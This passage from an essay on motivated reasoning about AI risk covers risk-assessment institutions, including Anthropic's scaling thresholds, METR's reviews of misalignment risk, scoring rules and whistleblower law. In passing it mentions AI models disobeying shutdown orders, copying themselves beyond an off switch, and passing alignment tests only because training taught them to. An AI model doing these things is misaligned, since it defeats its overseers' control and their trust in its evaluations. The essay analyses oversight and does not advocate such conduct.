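Arguments about AI risk change most people's estimates only slightly, and the short texts in Field's survey hardly moved experts either. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a study of about 570 people by the research group AI Impacts. When people read only arguments for the risk, they were a little more likely to raise their estimate of existential risk than to lower it, and the average increase was 1.3%. When they also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. Their answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so the 1.3% increase may not mean much.

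Ordinary factual reporting may reduce the distortion more than clever framing does, at least on a narrow question. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics, the people whom motivated reasoning should have made hardest to persuade, read either a newspaper article about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate articles strengthened their belief that the problem is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, but raised an overall index that also covered policy support, action and donations by only 0.07.

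Telling people how many experts agree can also correct factual beliefs. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change corrected misperceptions of that consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened belief in climate change by no more than 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that consensus messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Nobody could honestly claim a consensus on the risk of extinction, because expert estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A communicator could instead report the range of estimates, as in the rewritten warning.

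Campaigners often measure how well a message mobilises people rather than how well it informs them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to create demand for regulation. This may be good political advice, but someone who joins a campaign against AI out of concern for her children's education hasn't become better informed about whether people will lose control of it.

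### Pleasant remedies and false comfort

A communicator who chooses remedies to please an audience can mislead it about what the problem requires. Skuce made this objection to the painless geoengineering in Kahan's experiment, and it also applies to AI. An off switch would be useless against a system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere, even though the idea sounds reasonable to almost everyone. Someone who hears only about off switches may conclude that an off switch can handle the danger.

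Communicators can correct this by saying how much each proposal would achieve. The campaigner in the example might add that he thinks safety tests would cut the chance of losing control from 5% to 4%, and a halt would cut it to 1%. Some readers will then go back to doubting the 5%. An honest communicator has to accept that, because leaving the figures out to prevent it would distort readers' beliefs in a different way.

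Reassurance has a similar problem. Brodeur and colleagues found that positive messages about AI and the environment also increased support for government subsidies, so a company selling a product could use hope as effectively as a safety campaign could. A hopeful ending is not evidence that a danger is real, even in a truthful warning. Having a solution to global warming, for example, does not make it more likely that the planet is warming. If readers believe a warning more because it ends well, the ending may have calmed a fear that kept them from accepting good evidence, or it may have made them more willing to accept any claim.

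An experiment could test whether a hopeful ending removes a defence against unwelcome facts or makes readers more credulous. Researchers would add the same ending to true and false claims, such as accurate and altered reports of AI safety tests, and include enough of the data for a careful reader to spot the difference. If the ending removes a defence, it should raise belief in the accurate reports more than in the altered ones. If belief in both rises equally, the ending has made readers more credulous. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which reports were false.

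## Which institutions reduce the distortion?

The people who know most about an AI system usually work for the company that sells it, so careful wording alone can't stop their motives from influencing their estimates. Institutions can change what these people lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, or have someone else make the assessment. Experimenters have tested ideas close to three such designs on people's beliefs: separating assessment from its consequences, paying for accuracy, and using outside assessors. An experiment on hiring supports a fourth, setting standards in advance. The case for a fifth, protecting whistleblowers, rests on argument rather than experiment. Nobody appears to have tested any of the five on beliefs about AI.

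### Separate the assessment from the response

An official who would have to ban a popular chemical has more reason to hope it is safe than a scientist who only estimates the risk. A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, built on this idea in its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from risk management, which decides what to do about it given the costs and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two distinct in their reasoning and documents, but advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, partly because assessors need to know what the regulators have to decide.

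The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the physical science in one volume and ways to cut emissions in another, and it doesn't tell governments which policies to adopt. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, also describes what AI can do, what might go wrong and how people might manage the risks without recommending particular policies.

The best evidence for separation comes from a mock lawsuit. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the file on a motorcycle accident and offered them a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Some learned before reading whether they would represent the injured man or the driver he was suing. In this group, the injured man's side predicted about $18,500 more than the driver's. When people learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. Unlike Little and Nunnari's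 similar experiment, this one measured a factual prediction. But real assessors can seldom be so ignorant of what is at stake, because a scientist at a regulator knows that a high risk estimate may lead to a ban, even if someone else makes that decision.

Separating the science from the policy options also does little to stop the audience from judging one by the other. The climate panel had kept the two apart for more than twenty years when Campbell and Kay ran their experiments, and Republicans still seemed to judge the science by the remedy. Politicians also have some influence over the assessment, because governments approve the panel's summaries line by line. In 2014, government delegates reviewing the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the figures stayed in the full report.

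A deeper objection is that assessors can't avoid value judgments, as Rudner argued about scientists generally. Suppose 20% of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and people receive 1 unit. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 0.2% of people will develop tumours, but if small doses are harmless, none will. When the data can't decide between these assumptions, an assessor who picks the first "to be safe" has already made part of the manager's decision. The 1983 committee knew this and proposed that agencies write common guidelines for such choices.

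Suppose an AI model never disobeys a shutdown order in 100 independent trials. One assessor writes that there is no evidence of disobedience. Another writes that the true rate could be as high as 3%, roughly the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Both are right, and which statement goes in the summary depends on which mistake the writer fears more. Including both would reduce this distortion more than moving the assessor to a separate office.

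### Decide in advance what would trigger action

The fictional engineer applies a stricter standard to alarming results than to reassuring ones. She would find this harder if she had written down beforehand which result would change her mind. In a 2005 study, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found that people choosing a police chief gave more weight to whichever qualifications the male applicant had. The bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex. However, the study tested judgments of merit rather than beliefs about facts.

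Anthropic's version of this idea is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out levels of AI capability, the safeguards each would require, and a commitment to pause. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

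Some flexibility is sensible, because a threshold written years ahead may measure the wrong thing. But that flexibility also lets a company escape a sound threshold. Anthropic lists three revisions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met this threshold, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. A company can meet it by having a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace, making two years' progress in one. This second route also requires that AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that the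 trend would likely lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late. Anthropic first warned in its share prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

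But a forecast rests on vaguer evidence than a measurement, so motive can influence it more. "Expect" could mean a probability of 51% or 90%. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If the company named a probability in advance and an outsider made the forecast, it would be harder to adjust the meaning of "expect" to suit a motive.

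Measurements near a threshold are open to the same pressure. In August, Anthropic said the signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the figures in the private version of the company's report implied 1.97. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a change of less than 2% would move such a figure across the threshold, while METR's own interval for the later acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, a tiny bias could decide whether the threshold counts as met.

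The November statement does not prove that the threshold overcame Anthropic's reluctance, although the company could have waited. It was about to sell shares, and some investors would welcome faster progress. Meeting the threshold also required fairly little. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical AI development work, search for security threats and assess its models more systematically. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A threshold that triggered a long halt would be a much better test, because the staff judging whether the company had met it would have far more to dread.

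### Reward accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The most familiar one squares the error. A forecaster who reports a probability *r* gets a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't.

Suppose she believes that the probability of an accident is 20% but reports 5%, because a higher figure would delay her project. She expects a penalty of

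0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1805 + 0.0020 = 0.1825

If she reports 20%, she expects

0.2 × 0.80² + 0.8 × 0.20² = 0.1280 + 0.0320 = 0.1600

Someone who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. The rule would also lead the flood adviser to report 10% instead of 18%.

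The weakness is that the incentive is small. If each unit of penalty costs the forecaster $1,000, reporting 5% when she believes 20% costs her $22.50 on average. She may gladly pay that to protect her salary and her friendships at work.

A scoring rule also rewards people for sincerely reporting beliefs that dread has already distorted. But in the earlier model of beliefs that hurt, a large enough penalty does reduce self-deception. In that model, belief falls short of the evidence by *D*/*c*, where *D* measures dread and *c* measures the cost of departing from the evidence. If someone reports the belief she has talked herself into, and each unit of the squared penalty costs her 1 in the model's units, *c* rises by 2. If *D* is 0.05 and *c* starts at 0.5, *c* rises to 2.5 and the distortion shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.

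Researchers have tested paying people for accuracy more directly on belief than any other design, with mixed results. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, higher pay seldom reduced wishful thinking. In a 2015 study of American politics, John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Many participants probably didn't believe the answers they gave without payment, so the money may have changed what they said more than what they believed.

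The scoring rule doesn't reward honest forecasts of extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to collect the penalty, so only the penalty for a false alarm remains. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) × *r*², where *p* is the probability the forecaster believes and *r* is the one they report. This is smallest when *r* is zero, so a forecaster who thinks extinction has a 50% chance would do best to report 0%. Distant dates weaken the incentive further, because at 5% interest, $100 paid in 2100 is worth less than $3 today.

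Forecasters have tried several ways to score predictions without waiting for distant outcomes. One is to score questions that will have answers soon, but participants in the adversarial collaboration expected even one of the best such questions to settle little of their disagreement. Another, which Ezra Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. The 2022 forecasting tournament used it for some questions that nobody could otherwise score. Reciprocal scoring can produce careful estimates if each group tries to work out the truth because it expects the other to do so, but it rewards forecasters for repeating a shared fear or complacency if they expect the others to have it too.

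The third substitute is a bet in which the sceptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survived to the start of 2030. This is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone happy to borrow at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side without expecting a catastrophe, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely either man thought one was.

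### Bring in outside assessors

An outsider whose job and shares don't depend on the answer has less reason to distort it. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested this in 2010 by asking people to play auditors valuing a company for either its buyer or its seller. The participants' valuations favoured their client, even in private estimates where they were paid for accuracy. They seem to have believed their own biased figures, so replacing an interested assessor can reduce sincere bias as well as lying.

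METR reviewed Anthropic's assessments several times in 2026. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The report's finding about what the models could do relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Outsiders ought to check this kind of evidence because the staff were giving opinions about their own work.

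By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

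This result is useful because it separates the conclusion from the argument for it. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is no reason to expect the same of more capable models. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic might miss this and expect the next, more capable model to be safe too.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data for the next review and interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models of mid-July. But METR thought it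 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

Greater access made the reviewers better informed but didn't let readers check their reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. This may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

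Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that trust in METR would be misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one motive for leniency. It depends on Anthropic for access, which may create another, but its reviewers still published unwelcome findings in the months before a share sale.

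Who chooses and pays an assessor can affect how honestly the assessor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned auditors to about half of the plants, paid these auditors from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment measured what auditors reported, not what they believed, but a regulator needs honest reports either way.

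The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028. Because the audits are compulsory, a company can't stop inviting auditors after a bad review, but the law doesn't give auditors anything reliable to measure. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could compare smoke from a chimney with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A company's models may pass alignment tests only because training has taught them to do well on those tests. Until better methods exist, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures but will have to rely on judgment to assess the danger.

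### Protect people who bring bad news

Outsiders usually learn about a problem because an insider tells them. If people lose their jobs for speaking up, their colleagues will hear fewer warnings. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, those colleagues' denial makes the truth harder for everyone else to face.

Silence can also mislead people who don't want to be misled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious fault. If staff feel safe, someone complains 80% of the time when there is a fault and 10% of the time when there isn't. Hearing nothing should lower the manager's estimate to about 18%. Now suppose fear stops three out of four complaints. Someone then complains only 20% of the time when there is a fault and 2.5% when there isn't, so silence should lower the estimate only to about 45%. A manager who doesn't know that staff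 are frightened will still lower the estimate to 18%.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. Anthropic separately prohibits retaliation against staff who report breaches of its scaling policy.

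A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell whether such protection is working. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

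The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides have an interest in their own version, and the public can't see the messages that would settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have enforced less strictly against someone with better news. Managers may learn less whoever is right, because employees who merely suspect that colleagues lost their jobs for speaking candidly have a reason to keep quiet.

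SB 53 does not include outside evaluators such as METR among its named recipients of employee disclosures, although companies increasingly rely on them to find what insiders have missed. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list and specify what confidential information employees may share with them.

Protecting employees from dismissal doesn't ensure that anyone listens to their warnings or that the warnings are right. SB 53 is also designed to protect people who warn of danger. It doesn't cover a researcher at an AI safety charity who concludes that a danger is smaller than her employer has told its donors, though she may fear for her job as much as an engineer at OpenAI does. Her employer could promise in writing, before the research begins, to publish the result and keep funding her whatever she finds.
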